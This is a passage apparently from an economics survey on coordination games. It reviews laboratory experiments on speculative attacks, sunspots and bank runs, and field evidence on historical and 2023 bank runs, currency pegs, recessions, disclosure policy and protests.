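Ann's last switch takes them back to (b, a). For a broad class of games in which a higher action by one player encourages a higher action by the other, Veiel shows that vanishing symmetric noise leaves one outcome if and only if the game has no relevant cycle. A cycle is relevant if its actions belong to a set that players have no reason to leave and players are willing to choose those actions without being too certain that the other player will do their part.

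This problem doesn't arise in the attack game because players can only attack or stay out. Real speculators also choose how much to bet, and may be unsure about several features of the payoffs. Precise private information could then leave more than one outcome possible, even before anyone sees what the others are doing.

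## Do people in experiments behave as these models predict?

Laboratory experimenters can set θ, decide who sees whom, and run the same game with many groups. The results can provide evidence on three separate claims: that observing others changes the average rate of attack, that it makes outcomes vary more when θ stays the same, and that it creates several equilibria.

Changes in average behaviour, more variable outcomes and multiple equilibria are easy to confuse. Suppose ten people face the same θ many times, and on average five of them attack when they can't see each other. If the average rises to seven when they can, observation has changed average behaviour. If it stays at five but the group now swings between nobody and everybody attacking, observation has made outcomes more variable. Neither result shows that the game has several equilibria, because a game with only one can produce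 such swings when everyone copies a few early movers.

### Public and private information without observed actions

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups in which everyone knew the fundamental with groups in which each person had a private signal of it. Their 2002 draft, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, describes 25 sessions of 15 students each. In every situation, a student chose between a safe payoff of 20 or 50 points and attacking, which the instructions called A and B. A successful attack earned Y points, a random number between 10 and 90, and a failed attack earned nothing.

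A higher Y also meant a weaker status quo, so a high Y corresponds to a low θ. In most sessions, an attack succeeded if at least (80 − Y)/4 students joined, which is all 15 at Y = 20, ten at Y = 40 and five at Y = 60. In 13 sessions, everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw a private signal within 10 points of Y. Students chose without seeing the others' choices, but after each round they learned how many had attacked.

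For groups new to the game, the table compares the equilibrium cutoffs with the values of Y, or of the signal, above which students attacked.

| | Safe payoff of 20 | Safe payoff of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium cutoffs if everyone sees Y | 20 to 76 | 50 to 76 |
| Average cutoff when everyone saw Y | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| Equilibrium cutoff with private signals | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Average cutoff with private signals | 42.0 | 57.0 |

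With private signals and a safe payoff of 20, the prediction is almost exact, but with a safe payoff of 50, students attacked much more readily than predicted. About 92% of the choice patterns were consistent with a cutoff, as the theory assumes. Students also responded in the predicted direction when the safe payoff or the required number of attackers changed.

Public information made attacks somewhat more common. The value of Y at which attacks started to succeed was about 2.5 points lower when everyone saw Y, which raised the chance of a successful attack by about three percentage points. *Speculative Attacks: A Laboratory Study in Continuous Time* (Cheung and Friedman, 2009) reports a similar result from an experiment by Camille Cornand, in which attacks succeeded more often when people had two public signals than when one of the two was private.

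But public information did not make attacks harder to predict. Each session had two stages, with different safe payoffs. When everyone saw Y, a single value of Y separated all failed attacks from all successful ones in 24 of 26 stages. With private signals, this happened in only 9 of 24 stages, partly because random errors in the signals sometimes decided the outcome. The draft concludes that attacks were slightly more predictable with public information, while the published article concludes that predictability was about the same.

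Different groups settled on different cutoffs. With a safe payoff of 20 and the usual hurdle, attacks began to succeed at values of Y between about 33 and 48 in the nine new groups that saw Y (standard deviation 4.5), and between about 38 and 50 in the ten groups with private signals (standard deviation 4.0). Cutoffs therefore varied about as much among groups with private signals, where theory predicts one equilibrium, as among groups that saw Y, where it allows many, so differences between groups are poor evidence of multiple equilibria.

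This is less surprising if people do not reason as the theory supposes. Heinemann and colleagues cite other experiments in which people rarely got beyond three levels of beliefs about beliefs, far fewer than the contagion argument for a unique equilibrium requires. A simple rule fitted their public-information data best. Each student assumes that every other student will attack with probability 2/3, independently of the rest, and chooses the best response. This gives cutoffs of 40 and 52, close to what groups did. However, they found the 2/3 by searching for the best fit, so it still needs a test on new data.

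In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) compared the theory's prediction with that of a simpler Laplacian rule, under which a player treats every number of attackers as equally likely. The two predictions are the same when all players are alike, so he used games in which players differ. The Laplacian rule predicted individual choices better than the theory did. If people follow a rule like this, adding or removing equilibria in a model may not change what they do.

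### Watching an attack build up

Cheung and Friedman let people see an attack while they could still join or leave it. Groups of 4 to 11 students played 90-second periods in which each could switch between attacking and staying passive as often as they liked. The number of attackers required for success began at 110% of the group, which made success impossible, and then fell to a level that varied from period to period. Until an attack succeeded, players earned points at a rate of 100 per period while passive and nothing while attacking. Everyone attacking at that moment received a bonus of 100, and all players then earned the passive rate.

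The experimenters could show or hide two lines on everyone's screen, one for the current size of the attack and one for the size it needed. Attacks succeeded in 233 of the 344 periods in which success was possible. When the required size fell to three-quarters of the group, more than 70% of attacks succeeded if players could see both lines, compared with about 20% if they could see neither. When an attack needed 95% of the group, fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded, regardless of what players could see.

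These comparisons use periods in which all players had the same weight. A statistical model of when attacks succeed gives similar results. In that model, displaying the attack more than tripled the rate of success at any moment, and displaying the requirement almost tripled it. Attacks also came sooner when the requirement fell quickly.

In a group this small, one person's move can be worth making for its effect on the others. Suppose eight people are playing and six must attack for the attack to succeed. Once five have joined, any of the other three who can see the attack knows that joining will earn the bonus. Until then, an attacker loses about 1.1 points a second, so it is better to wait, but attacking for ten seconds loses only 11 points and may persuade others that the attack is close to succeeding. Cheung and Friedman describe some of the surges in their data as a "home-grown signaling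 process" of this kind.

A surge followed by a retreat does not prove that people were responding to each other, because this pattern also occurred when nobody could see it. In one period, eight ordinary players and one with five times their weight could see neither line. Several attacked after about 20 seconds, but the attack levelled off and was fading by 27 seconds. It revived at 41 seconds and succeeded four and a half seconds later, when the large player joined. The attackers earned about 190 points each and the passive players 100. One player who had given up just before the end earned 89.

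A large player generally made success more likely, but making that player larger or better informed had no significant further effect. So a leader can help a group coordinate without being perfectly informed.

The experiment is strong evidence that observation changes average behaviour, but much weaker evidence about its effect on variability. In the periods when an attack needed three-quarters of the group, someone who always bet on the more common outcome would have been wrong slightly less than 30% of the time with both lines visible and about 20% of the time with neither visible. Most of the effect was a shift from failure to success.

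The treatments also did not change the game from having one equilibrium to having several. Only the large player, in some periods, had private information about the required size. Everyone staying passive was therefore an equilibrium even when both lines were hidden, and in many cases so was everyone attacking at an agreed moment. Visibility seems to have helped groups reach the outcome that paid them more.

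Seeing what others do can speed up decisions in other games too. Cheung and Friedman describe an experiment by Brunnermeier and Morgan in which six players decided when to leave, and the game ended when the third one left. The payoff to those three grew with time, so each player wanted to wait but still be among the first three to leave. Players left sooner when they had better information about the others' choices.

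### Choosing in sequence

Costain, Heinemann and Ockenfels ran the experiment that bears most directly on variability, a test of Costain's herding model. People could switch only once, from staying out to attacking. Cheung and Friedman report that when everyone chose at the same time, the chance of success rose almost in a straight line as the fundamental weakened. When people chose in sequence, attacks could succeed or fail over a wide range of fundamentals.

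This supports the claim that observing earlier choices makes the outcome vary more for the same θ. It fits a model with several equilibria and Costain's single herding equilibrium equally well.

An early move can influence a later one in two ways. It may show that the first person had good news about θ (the learning effect), and it removes any doubt about whether that person will take part (the complementarity effect). Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman use these terms in *The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information* (2014), where they study an investment game in which two people with private information can choose when to act. Someone optimistic enough invests at once, and this can persuade a partner who would otherwise have stayed out.

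In an earlier draft under the same title, Brindisi and Hyndman (2011) report that the learning effect had more influence on behaviour in their experiments. People also did better when they could choose their timing than when they had to act simultaneously, as the theory predicts.

These two effects correspond to the evidence about θ and about A in a queue of depositors, and the evidence about A is what can allow several equilibria. If people attend mainly to what a choice reveals about θ, visible choices may do less to restore multiplicity than the models suggest. But a single partner's final choice is a weak test of this, because the number of people attacking in a large crowd may be much stronger evidence of the likely outcome than one person's move is in a pair.

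### Withdrawals and deposits in a laboratory bank

Experiments on bank runs usually include some participants who need their money early, as in Diamond and Dybvig's standard model. The others earn more by leaving their money in the bank if enough people do the same. A visible withdrawal is therefore ambiguous, because it may come from someone who simply needed cash.

Suppose a third of depositors need cash and always withdraw, while a fifth of the others withdraw out of fear. Only about 29% of withdrawals are due to fear. But a depositor who visibly leaves money in the bank certainly didn't need cash and wasn't afraid enough to withdraw. An observer should therefore learn more about the mood of the other depositors from one person staying than from one person withdrawing. A calm depositor near the front of the line may prevent a run.

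Some people appear to understand that they can help prevent a bank run by letting others see them leave their money in the bank. *Ki rohan a bankba?* ("Who rushes to the bank?", 2018) describes an experiment in which participants could make a costly effort to arrive early. Some did so for this reason, and their visible decisions made it easier for the group to avoid a run.

On average, depositors made about the same effort to arrive early whether or not later depositors could see earlier choices, and whether or not they needed cash themselves. Some rushed because they did not recognise that visible choices could help prevent a run. Dislike of losses was also an important influence on who came first. These results measure only the rush to arrive, so observation could still affect what people did once they reached the front.

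### Following an irrelevant signal

Sunspot experiments test whether an irrelevant event can determine what a group does. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) found that groups readily coordinated on a conspicuous but irrelevant public signal. Highly correlated private signals also influenced behaviour, even when following them was not an equilibrium. Adding private signals weakened the effect of public ones.

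The same may be true of bank runs. Heinemann and Moradi (2018), in *Sunspots in Global Games*, describe a study by Arifovic and Jiang in which irrelevant public announcements affected groups only in games where different groups were already likely to reach different outcomes. In those games people are least sure what others will do, so an uninformative announcement may be their best guide.

In their own experiment, Heinemann and Moradi tested whether a sunspot could matter when theory leaves only one equilibrium. They formed 22 groups of eight. In each situation, a participant could take a safe 33 points or invest. Investing paid 58 points if at least θ members of the group invested and 8 if not, so it was worthwhile if the chance of success exceeded one half. For one point, participants could also read a message telling them whether to invest. They knew that the computer chose the message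 at random and that everyone who paid saw the same one.

Eight groups knew θ exactly. In the other 14, each person had a private signal whose error had a standard deviation of 0.5 or 2. According to the standard theory, nobody with private signals should buy the message, because players ignore it in the unique equilibrium. If everybody knows θ and it is between 1 and 8, the whole group can follow the message in equilibrium. Each member then gets an average of 44.5 points after paying for the message, compared with 33 if nobody invests and 58 if everybody does.

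In three of the eight groups that knew θ and four of the 14 with private signals, following the message became the most common choice for some intermediate range of θ or of the signals, at least for a time. These numbers are too small to show that sunspots had less influence when theory predicted a single equilibrium. From round to round, strategies that used the message became less common when θ was public and more common when private signals were very noisy, which is not the pattern one might expect learning to produce.

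People who bought the message seem to have done so because they thought others would. On average, participants expected twice as many members of their group to follow it as actually did. People can therefore follow a sunspot because they are mistaken about what others will do, even when there is no second equilibrium. But most groups eventually ignored the message, and the share of all choices that followed it fell from about 15% in the first three rounds to 7.5% in the last three.

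In *Believe it or Not*, Battiston and Harrison (2023) combined a sunspot with observation of other people. In each round, the members of a group of four chose between a red and a blue asset. Each member earned $5 for every other member who chose the same asset, plus their private value for that asset, which was between $0 and $5 and changed every round. Before they chose, the experimenter drew a ball from an urn and turned every screen red or blue. If the whole group followed the colour, each member would earn $17.50 on average. If they all chose the asset with the higher private value instead, the average would be about $11.50.

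At first people followed the colour about half the time, as they would by chance. By the last of the 80 rounds, they did so more than 90% of the time. In alternating blocks of 20 rounds, they also received information about others' choices in the previous round. Some saw one other member's choice, some belonged to a network in which two of the four saw two members' choices, and some learned how many of the group had chosen red.

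More information about the others made people less likely to follow the screen's colour. In the first 20 rounds, those in the richer network followed it about 21 percentage points less often than people who saw one other member's choice, and those who saw the group total followed it about 23 points less often. Battiston and Harrison suggest that the information was a distraction. If someone chose red on a red screen, an observer could not tell whether they were following the screen or had a high private value for red.

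This evidence is too weak to show that seeing others always hinders coordination. People who saw no choices followed the colour about as often as those who saw one other member's choice. The differences in earnings over the first 20 rounds were not statistically significant, and the treatment with the group total had only six groups. The information also came from the previous round, when the screen might have been a different colour, so people could not use it to match the others' current choices.

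Reminding people of a rule they could all use helped much more than showing them what others had done. After each block, most groups learned what they would have earned if everyone had followed the colour. Battiston and Harrison compared these groups with others that received no such hint, and estimated that the hint made people about 18 percentage points more likely to follow the colour in the next block.

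### How could an experiment show several equilibria?

Each time a group plays, the experimenter sees only one outcome and can't see which others would have been equilibria. Different outcomes in different groups are not enough to show that there were several equilibria, as the groups with private signals showed in the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues. Different outcomes in the same group at the same θ may come from private errors or from chance in the first few moves. People may also dislike risk, which changes the equilibrium cutoffs, or may not yet have settled into an equilibrium.

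Large samples are also expensive. People in the same group influence each other, so a session with 15 participants provides only one independent observation of how a group coordinates.

Random messages come closest to solving the problem. When a message changes what a group does at a given θ, neither θ nor the group's habits can explain the change, because the message was chosen at random. But Heinemann and Moradi's groups sometimes followed messages even when there was only one equilibrium in theory. A convincing test therefore has to show that messages have a much larger effect when there are several equilibria in theory than when there is only one.

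None of these experiments combined a random message with a live view of the attack, but the models suggest how to do it. With private noise of σ_x = 0.3, an experimenter could give some groups a public record of the attack with σ_ε = 1.5 and others one with σ_ε = 1, which lie on either side of the threshold for several equilibria, and show all of them a random message first. If the model is right, the message should matter much more to the groups with the better record. (The exact threshold would differ somewhat, because the model assumes a continuum of players.)

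Heinemann and colleagues found small differences between their public and private sessions, and conjecture from this that behaviour changes continuously as private information becomes more precise, even where the set of equilibria changes abruptly. If the same is true of observed actions, messages might gradually become more influential as the record improves, with no visible break at the threshold. This would support the claim that observation makes outcomes more variable, but it would not settle whether the claim about equilibria is true.

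An experiment could also vary where people start. In the earlier bank example, the queue's initial size decided the outcome only when people had precise glimpses of it. An experimenter could assign starting positions at random, let people switch freely, and pay them according to their positions when time ran out. Cheung and Friedman's game does not allow this comparison, because a successful attack ends the contest before a group can settle into it. If starting positions still decided the outcome after many chances to switch, but only when glimpses were precise, that would be strong evidence of two stable outcomes for the same θ. The groups with noisy glimpses would show how much of the effect was due to people simply staying where they had been put.

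## Can watching others explain bank runs, currency attacks and recessions?

The same game can describe bank runs, currency attacks and recessions. Outside the laboratory, researchers can't set θ or replay a crisis with the same people, but after a bank run they can find out who withdrew money, what those people could have seen beforehand and how strong the bank was. The evidence on bank runs is the most detailed, because banks record every withdrawal.

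| Attack game | Bank | Currency peg | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The bank stays open | The exchange rate stays fixed | Activity stays low |
| Strength (θ) | Share of deposits the bank can pay out at short notice | Reserves, and the central bank's willingness to use them | Share of firms that must expand before expanding pays |
| Attack (A) | Share of deposits withdrawn | Amount of currency sold | Share of firms that expand |
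| Action signals | Queues, news, social media | Falling reserves, customers' orders | Firms' own orders, official statistics |

A bank's θ includes both the cash in its vault and what it can borrow in time. In the last column, the "attackers" are firms that expand during a slump, so a successful attack is a good outcome.

A social media post falls between a private signal and a public one, because thousands of people may read it without knowing which other depositors have read it. Banks can partly control how visible withdrawals are. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* points out that banks traditionally built large lobbies so that queues would not reach the street.

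### Two theories of bank runs

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard theory of bank runs. People don't know when they will need their money, so a bank offers them a good return even if they withdraw early. It can do this because most of them won't. Suppose each dollar deposited grows to $2 if the bank leaves it invested, but is worth only $1 if the bank recovers it early. The bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early, and a quarter of depositors turn out to need their money then.

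If only those depositors withdraw, everyone else gets about $1.93 by waiting. But if more than 82% withdraw, waiting pays less than $1.10, and at 91% the bank has nothing left. Patient depositors should therefore wait if they expect the others to wait, and withdraw if they expect a run. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even a sunspot might determine which happens.

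Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, changed the model so that the bank's investments may fail and each depositor has a slightly different private signal of how likely they are to succeed. As in other global games, this leaves only one equilibrium, in which a run happens when the fundamental is below a threshold. Proving this took a new method because, unlike attacking in the attack game, withdrawing does not always become more attractive as more people do it. The incentive to withdraw is strongest when the bank is just about to run out of money. After that, each further withdrawal reduces the chance that others who withdraw will be paid.

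The next table applies their formula to the same example, with investments that pay $2 if they succeed and nothing if they fail. In this simplified version, depositors do not mind risk, and their signals are almost exact.

| Promised early payment | Withdrawing is best even if no other patient depositor does | A run occurs |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Chance of success below 50% | Below 50% |
| $1.05 | Below 53% | Below 66% |
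| $1.10 | Below 57% | Below 80% |

When the bank promises $1.10 and the chance of success is between 57% and 80%, depositors run only because they expect each other to. Goldstein and Pauzner call these runs panic-based, although the fundamental fully determines when they happen, which makes them predictable. So even if runs mostly hit weak banks, depositors might have stayed had they expected others to stay, and a panic can happen when there is only one equilibrium.

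Depositors in both theories decide without seeing how many others are withdrawing. The results for public records and private glimpses suggest that Goldstein and Pauzner's model would again have several equilibria if depositors could see this number precisely enough. The field evidence therefore needs to show whether depositors respond to each other's withdrawals, and whether they respond strongly enough that the same bank could have either survived or failed.

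### Following neighbours to the bank

*Market Contagion* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2000) studies the Emigrant Industrial Savings Bank in New York, most of whose depositors were Irish immigrants. The bank faced a small run in December 1854, after another bank got into difficulties, and a larger one in autumn 1857, during an international financial crisis. It had recorded which Irish county each depositor came from, which is a good guide to who knew whom. About half of the Irish people who married at a church near the bank married someone from their own county.

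Kelly and Ó Gráda compared everyone who closed an account during each panic with a one-in-ten sample of those who did not. County of origin distinguished the two groups better than account size, occupation or time in America. In 1857, 74% of the sampled depositors from Kerry closed their accounts, compared with 17% of those from Donegal. Correcting for the sampling lowers these figures to about 22% and 2%. Depositors from the same counties tended to run in both panics, and in 1857 people from different counties tended to close their accounts in different weeks.

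All these people had money in the same bank, so its strength cannot explain why some ran and others stayed. Those who ran may have followed their friends, but they may also have shared experiences that made them nervous. Kelly and Ó Gráda mention well-publicised frauds at Irish savings banks in 1848, two of them in Kerry. They doubt that the frauds explain the pattern, since people who remembered them would probably not have opened an account, but they cannot rule it out.

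The two panics also seem to have spread differently. Ó Gráda and White (2003), in *The Panics of 1854 and 1857*, conclude that contagion was the main cause of the 1854 panic, which remained local. The 1857 panic began with businessmen and other sophisticated depositors, and less informed people followed. When people who understand banking withdraw first, their withdrawals are evidence about θ, so others may reasonably follow even if they do not expect a general run.

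Iyer and Puri (2012), in *Understanding Bank Runs*, follow a bank run minute by minute. On 13 March 2001, the largest cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped paying depositors after a fraud. People then began to withdraw money from a smaller cooperative bank in the same city, although it held only 0.001% of its assets in the failed bank. The press did not report on the smaller bank. The bank had no cash machines, so anyone who wanted cash immediately had to queue.

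The bank required new customers to be introduced by an existing one, and Iyer and Puri used these introductions to reconstruct social networks. A depositor was more likely to run if others with the same introducer, or from the same neighbourhood, had already run. In an estimate based on models of infectious disease, contact with someone who had run raised the probability of running from 2.8% to about 6%. When several people with the same introducer ran, they stood next to each other in the queue about 35% of the time, compared with the roughly 6% expected if they had arrived independently. Within a neighbourhood, only withdrawals by members of a depositor's own ethnic group had a significant effect, which suggests that people learned about the run from acquaintances and not just from seeing a queue.

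These results are good evidence that depositors influence each other, since shared wealth or education would not easily explain why people arrived together. But people who had been with the bank for a long time, or had ever borrowed from it, were less likely to run, even when others in their network did.

The run stopped within days, without help from the central bank. About 3% of people with current or savings accounts had withdrawn most of their money. That share understates the danger to the bank, because people with larger balances were more likely to run. The runners had held about 18% of the money in accounts small enough to be fully covered by deposit insurance.

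There can be a second equilibrium even if a run dies out by itself. In the earlier example of people glimpsing a queue, with σ_z = 0.2 and θ = 0.5, attacks by 0.7% and 99.3% of players were both steady states. Ten more attackers would lead only about one other person to join when very few people are attacking, but about twenty when about half are. Iyer and Puri measured how people influenced each other during a small run, but whether there was a second equilibrium depends on how people would have behaved during a much larger one.

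### Twenty-two runs in March 2023

Depositors today rarely need to queue to withdraw their money. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential records of transfers between American banks to study the March 2023 crisis, in which Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. They examined 663 banks that sent at least 30 payments a day, and counted a bank as having a run if its net outflow on any day between 9 and 14 March was more than five standard deviations above its usual level.

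By this measure 22 banks had runs, and some had withdrawals equal to 10% of their assets in a single day. A few very large depositors withdrew most of the money, while payments by ordinary households were about the same as on other days. A company that moves hundreds of millions of dollars does not fit the assumption that no single depositor's withdrawal affects the total. It is closer to the large player in the experiments, whose decision could determine whether an attack succeeded.

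Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were more likely to have a run, but many banks with worse balance sheets had none. Having publicly traded shares also strongly predicted a run. About 7% of the listed banks in the sample had one, compared with 1% of the others. Listed banks may differ in other ways, such as size, so share prices may not explain the whole gap. But outflows were related to share prices only on the days of the runs. Most of the money withdrawn on Friday 10 March left after regulators announced that Silicon Valley Bank had failed.

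Cipriani and colleagues conclude that public signals helped depositors coordinate. This conclusion fits a model with several equilibria, in which a falling share price or a failure elsewhere determines which weak banks suffer runs. It also fits a single equilibrium that is very sensitive to public news, or one in which depositors knew things about these banks that do not appear in the banks' accounts. The abstract of the paper's June 2026 revision gives both fundamental and non-fundamental causes, as the earlier version did.

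The withdrawn deposits mostly went to the largest banks, which could therefore see which banks were losing them. On Monday 13 March, only these large banks reduced their own payments to the banks with runs. They seem to have responded to a precise private signal of depositors' actions that most depositors did not have.

Everyone else could watch social media. Cipriani and colleagues report that Cookson and co-authors found that share prices fell more at banks that people discussed more on Twitter, and that negative tweets were linked to price changes within the same day. But share prices are an imperfect guide to withdrawals, since only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% had a run. Tweets could also follow bad news instead of causing withdrawals. A tweet about unrealised losses is a signal of θ, while a tweet saying "we have moved our money" is an action signal, and a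 correlation between tweets and prices cannot show which kind mattered. The speed of the runs did not require social media either, because the electronic transfers that made it possible already existed when depositors ran on Continental Illinois in 1984.

### Were the banks that failed already weak?

Most studies of runs cover one crisis or a few banks. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search historical newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. They matched them to the banks' accounts.

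Weak banks were considerably more likely to suffer runs, but strong banks sometimes did too, especially after the stock market fell or another bank in the same city had a run. More banks survived a run than failed. Of the banks in the weakest tenth that suffered a run, 59% failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did.

The survivors often paid everyone who asked, received new money from their owners or borrowed from other banks. In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank closed temporarily and later reopened. A simplified balance sheet, based on the model Correia and colleagues use, shows how closing temporarily could save a bank. Suppose a bank has $90 of deposits, $20 of cash and some loans. If nobody runs, it can repay its depositors as long as the loans bring in $70. If a run forces it into a liquidation that destroys a fifth of the loans' value, the loans must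 be worth at least $87.50 to repay depositors in full. If they are worth between $70 and $87.50, the bank's survival depends on what depositors expect. If the bank can instead close, let examiners confirm that it is sound and reopen, at a cost of 5% of the loans' value, that range shrinks to between $70 and about $73.70.

Runs therefore seem able to destroy fewer banks than Diamond and Dybvig's model implies. Many strong banks could find enough money or time to survive even a heavy run, so in the terms of the attack game their θ was effectively above 1. This does not settle whether weaker banks would have failed if nobody had run. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, too, the banks that fail are weak, but some would have survived without a panic.

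Runs that started by mistake provide a better test. Correia and colleagues identified 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. Only about six of these banks (11%) failed, and those were weak or fraudulent. This is strong evidence that a false rumour cannot easily destroy a healthy bank. But six failures are too few to tell how many of the weak banks would have survived without the rumour. Correia and colleagues also note that an insolvent bank can stay open for some time, so a run may determine when it fails, even if not whether it fails.

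Even at banks that survived a run, deposits and loans fell by about 7% of the banks' earlier assets and stayed lower for more than four years. Runs on weak banks also reduced a measure of local manufacturing by about 5%, but runs on strong banks had no such effect.

### What currency traders can see

A central bank defends a currency peg by buying its own currency with foreign reserves. When it publishes its reserves, everyone can see how much it has left and roughly how much speculators have sold. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* compares the change in reserves to a signal of the attack's lead, A − θ, because speculators want to know whether the attack is close to exhausting the defence.

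Banks that trade currencies can also see their own customers' orders. A dealer who receives many orders to sell pesos knows that some people are attacking, but not how many orders other dealers have received. Traders also talk to one another about their positions. These orders and conversations are private action signals, and if they are precise enough, they can support several equilibria even when the central bank publishes nothing.

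However, reserves that a central bank sold last week are already gone. Private estimates of those sales therefore tend to lead to a single outcome, as do late movers' separate observations of what early movers did. A published figure for the sales can still allow several outcomes.

In real crises, it is seldom clear whether people are copying each other or reacting to news that the economy is getting weaker. Angeletos and Werning describe how the forward price of the peso worsened steadily in Argentina in 2001 while bank deposits fell. Either explanation could account for this decline, as it could for any attack in which reserves fall while the country's prospects worsen.

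### Recessions without a villain

In a recession, the players are firms deciding whether to expand. When a factory adds a second shift, its workers spend the extra wages, which gives other firms more reason to expand. Suppose a second shift costs a firm 1 and brings in 0.6 plus 0.8 times the share of other firms that also add one. Adding the shift is then profitable if more than half of the other firms do the same, so everyone expanding and nobody expanding are both equilibria.

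Firms have two kinds of action signal. Their own order books give them private information about how busy their customers are. Official statistics on output and employment are public, but they describe the past and contain errors. The delay may matter more than the errors to a firm that wants to know what others are doing now. Suppose an index of activity has a typical measurement error of two points and is published two months late, by which time activity has typically moved five points up or down. The index then differs from current activity by about 5.4 points on a typical reading. Halving the measurement error reduces this gap only to 5.1 points, while publishing a month earlier reduces it to about 4.1, if monthly changes in activity are independent.

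In *Coordinating Business Cycles*, which Chamley discussed in 2015, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel built a full model of the economy around this kind of coordination. Each firm chooses whether to operate at high or low capacity. High capacity has a fixed cost and is more profitable when demand is strong. Demand in turn depends on how many other firms choose high capacity. With full information, the model could have several equilibria. It has only one because firms get slightly different private signals of productivity, as in a global game.

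Even so, the economy can settle at either a high or a low level of activity, because today's choices affect how much capital firms have tomorrow. In a much simpler example, firms choose high capacity whenever productivity multiplied by the capital stock is at least 1. Each year, capital moves three-tenths of the way towards 1.2 if firms choose high capacity, and towards 0.8 if they choose low. Productivity is normally 1.

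| Length of a fall in productivity to 0.8 | Capital when productivity recovers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.08 | Firms return to high capacity, and capital climbs back to 1.2 |
| Two years | 0.996 | Firms stay at low capacity, and capital keeps falling towards 0.8 |

The firms' choice is unique at every date, so no sunspot could change it. But knowing only that productivity is back to 1 is not enough to tell whether the economy is booming or depressed. The model also differs from one whose single equilibrium is very sensitive to news. Small shocks have modest effects unless the economy is near the point where firms change their behaviour, and the effects of a large temporary shock can last almost indefinitely.

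Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel calibrated their model to the American economy and found that it could account for several features of the 2007–2009 recession and the weak recovery that followed. In their account, the shock was large enough to move the economy from the high steady state towards the low one. Government spending usually reduces welfare in the model, but can raise it when the economy is moving between the two steady states.

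This supports coordination as a possible reason why slumps last, but not the idea that firms cause slumps by watching each other. Firms in the model respond to productivity and to the capital stock left by past investment, without observing what others are doing now. Slower productivity growth or an ageing workforce could also produce a weak recovery. Observation matters more in Chamley's theory, where firms learn about conditions from past activity, but that theory also has a single equilibrium under certain conditions.

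### Does publishing the figures calm people or coordinate them?

Regulators could publish deposit withdrawals every hour, and statistical agencies could publish data on economic activity much sooner than they do. In the models, whether this would help or do harm depends on what would have happened without the figures.

In the attack game with c = 0.3 and σ_x = 0.1, a bank fails if θ is below 0.7 when depositors have only private signals. The table shows what can happen to different banks if the regulator publishes a running record of withdrawals (with σ_ε = 1) while depositors can still change their minds, and the record happens to contain no error.

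| Strength of the bank | No published record | Published record of withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | Fails | Fails |
| θ = 0.5 | Fails | Fails or survives |
| θ = 0.8 | Survives | Fails or survives |
| θ = 0.9 | Survives | Survives |

Publishing live withdrawal figures creates a chance of survival for the bank with θ = 0.5, since depositors who see almost no withdrawals have good reason to stay, but it creates a risk of failure for the bank with θ = 0.8. A regulator who wants to protect sound banks should therefore be more cautious about publishing when those banks are already safe. The model doesn't give the probability of either outcome, so it can't show that publishing is worthwhile even for the weaker bank.

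Publishing a bank's reserves can be safer than publishing its withdrawals. With the same private signals, a public estimate of θ with σ_p = 0.3 leaves only one equilibrium. The record of withdrawals acts as a more precise public signal, with σ_p = 0.1, because it combines what thousands of depositors know. Convincing proof that a bank can pay everyone removes any reason to run, but if it can pay only half of its depositors, equally convincing proof of that lets them work out exactly how many others would have to run for it to fail.

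News that a bank has survived a run tends to discourage another, but a detailed report on the same run can encourage one if it shows that the bank barely survived. More accurate figures can also make the outcome depend more on the errors that remain. An agency that plans to publish provisional figures quickly should therefore consider how people would respond to an error, as well as how often it will make one.

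A regulator's silence can also influence depositors. If the regulator usually publishes good figures and withholds bad ones, depositors will treat silence as bad news. Without official figures, they may also rely on queues, rumours and social media, which can coordinate a run. A fixed timetable avoids the first problem but forces the regulator to publish at dangerous moments.

Changing the payoffs is more reliable than choosing the right amount of information. In Diamond and Dybvig's example, the bank could promise to stop paying once some share of deposits between 25% and 82% had been withdrawn. Patient depositors would then always do at least as well by waiting, so they would have no reason to run, whatever they saw. Deposit insurance can have the same effect. It works even when the bank does not know in advance how many people will need their money, whereas suspending payments would then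 leave some of them without cash.

A deposit guarantee has to cover the people who might run, and they have to trust it. In Gujarat, depositors with larger balances were more likely to withdraw, even when their balances were within the insurance limit, perhaps because the insurer was slow to pay. On a Sunday in March 2023, the American government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, yet 19 other banks had runs the next day. Those banks survived by borrowing heavily, mostly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks. Most of them borrowed more than they had lost and ended up with more cash than before.

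For data on economic activity, the table works in reverse, because a successful "attack" is a recovery. If firms would have stayed cautious without the figures, publishing them quickly and accurately creates a chance that firms will expand together. If firms would have expanded anyway, it creates a risk that they will all wait after one weak number. A government can reduce that risk by making expansion worthwhile even for a firm that expects few others to expand, for instance with a temporary subsidy. In the second-shift example, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.4 per firm would be enough to make firms expand whatever the latest statistics showed.

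## Can visible turnout explain protests and revolutions?

A protest fits the attack game closely. The status quo is a regime, and θ is the share of potential protesters who must turn out to bring it down. A is the actual turnout, and c is what a protester risks, such as a beating, an arrest or a lost job. People learn about turnout by looking out of the window, seeing photographs and reading estimates, which often differ. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that organisers of Hong Kong's yearly July 1 march give higher figures than independent observers, while the police give lower ones. The organisers' and police figures can differ by hundreds of thousands.

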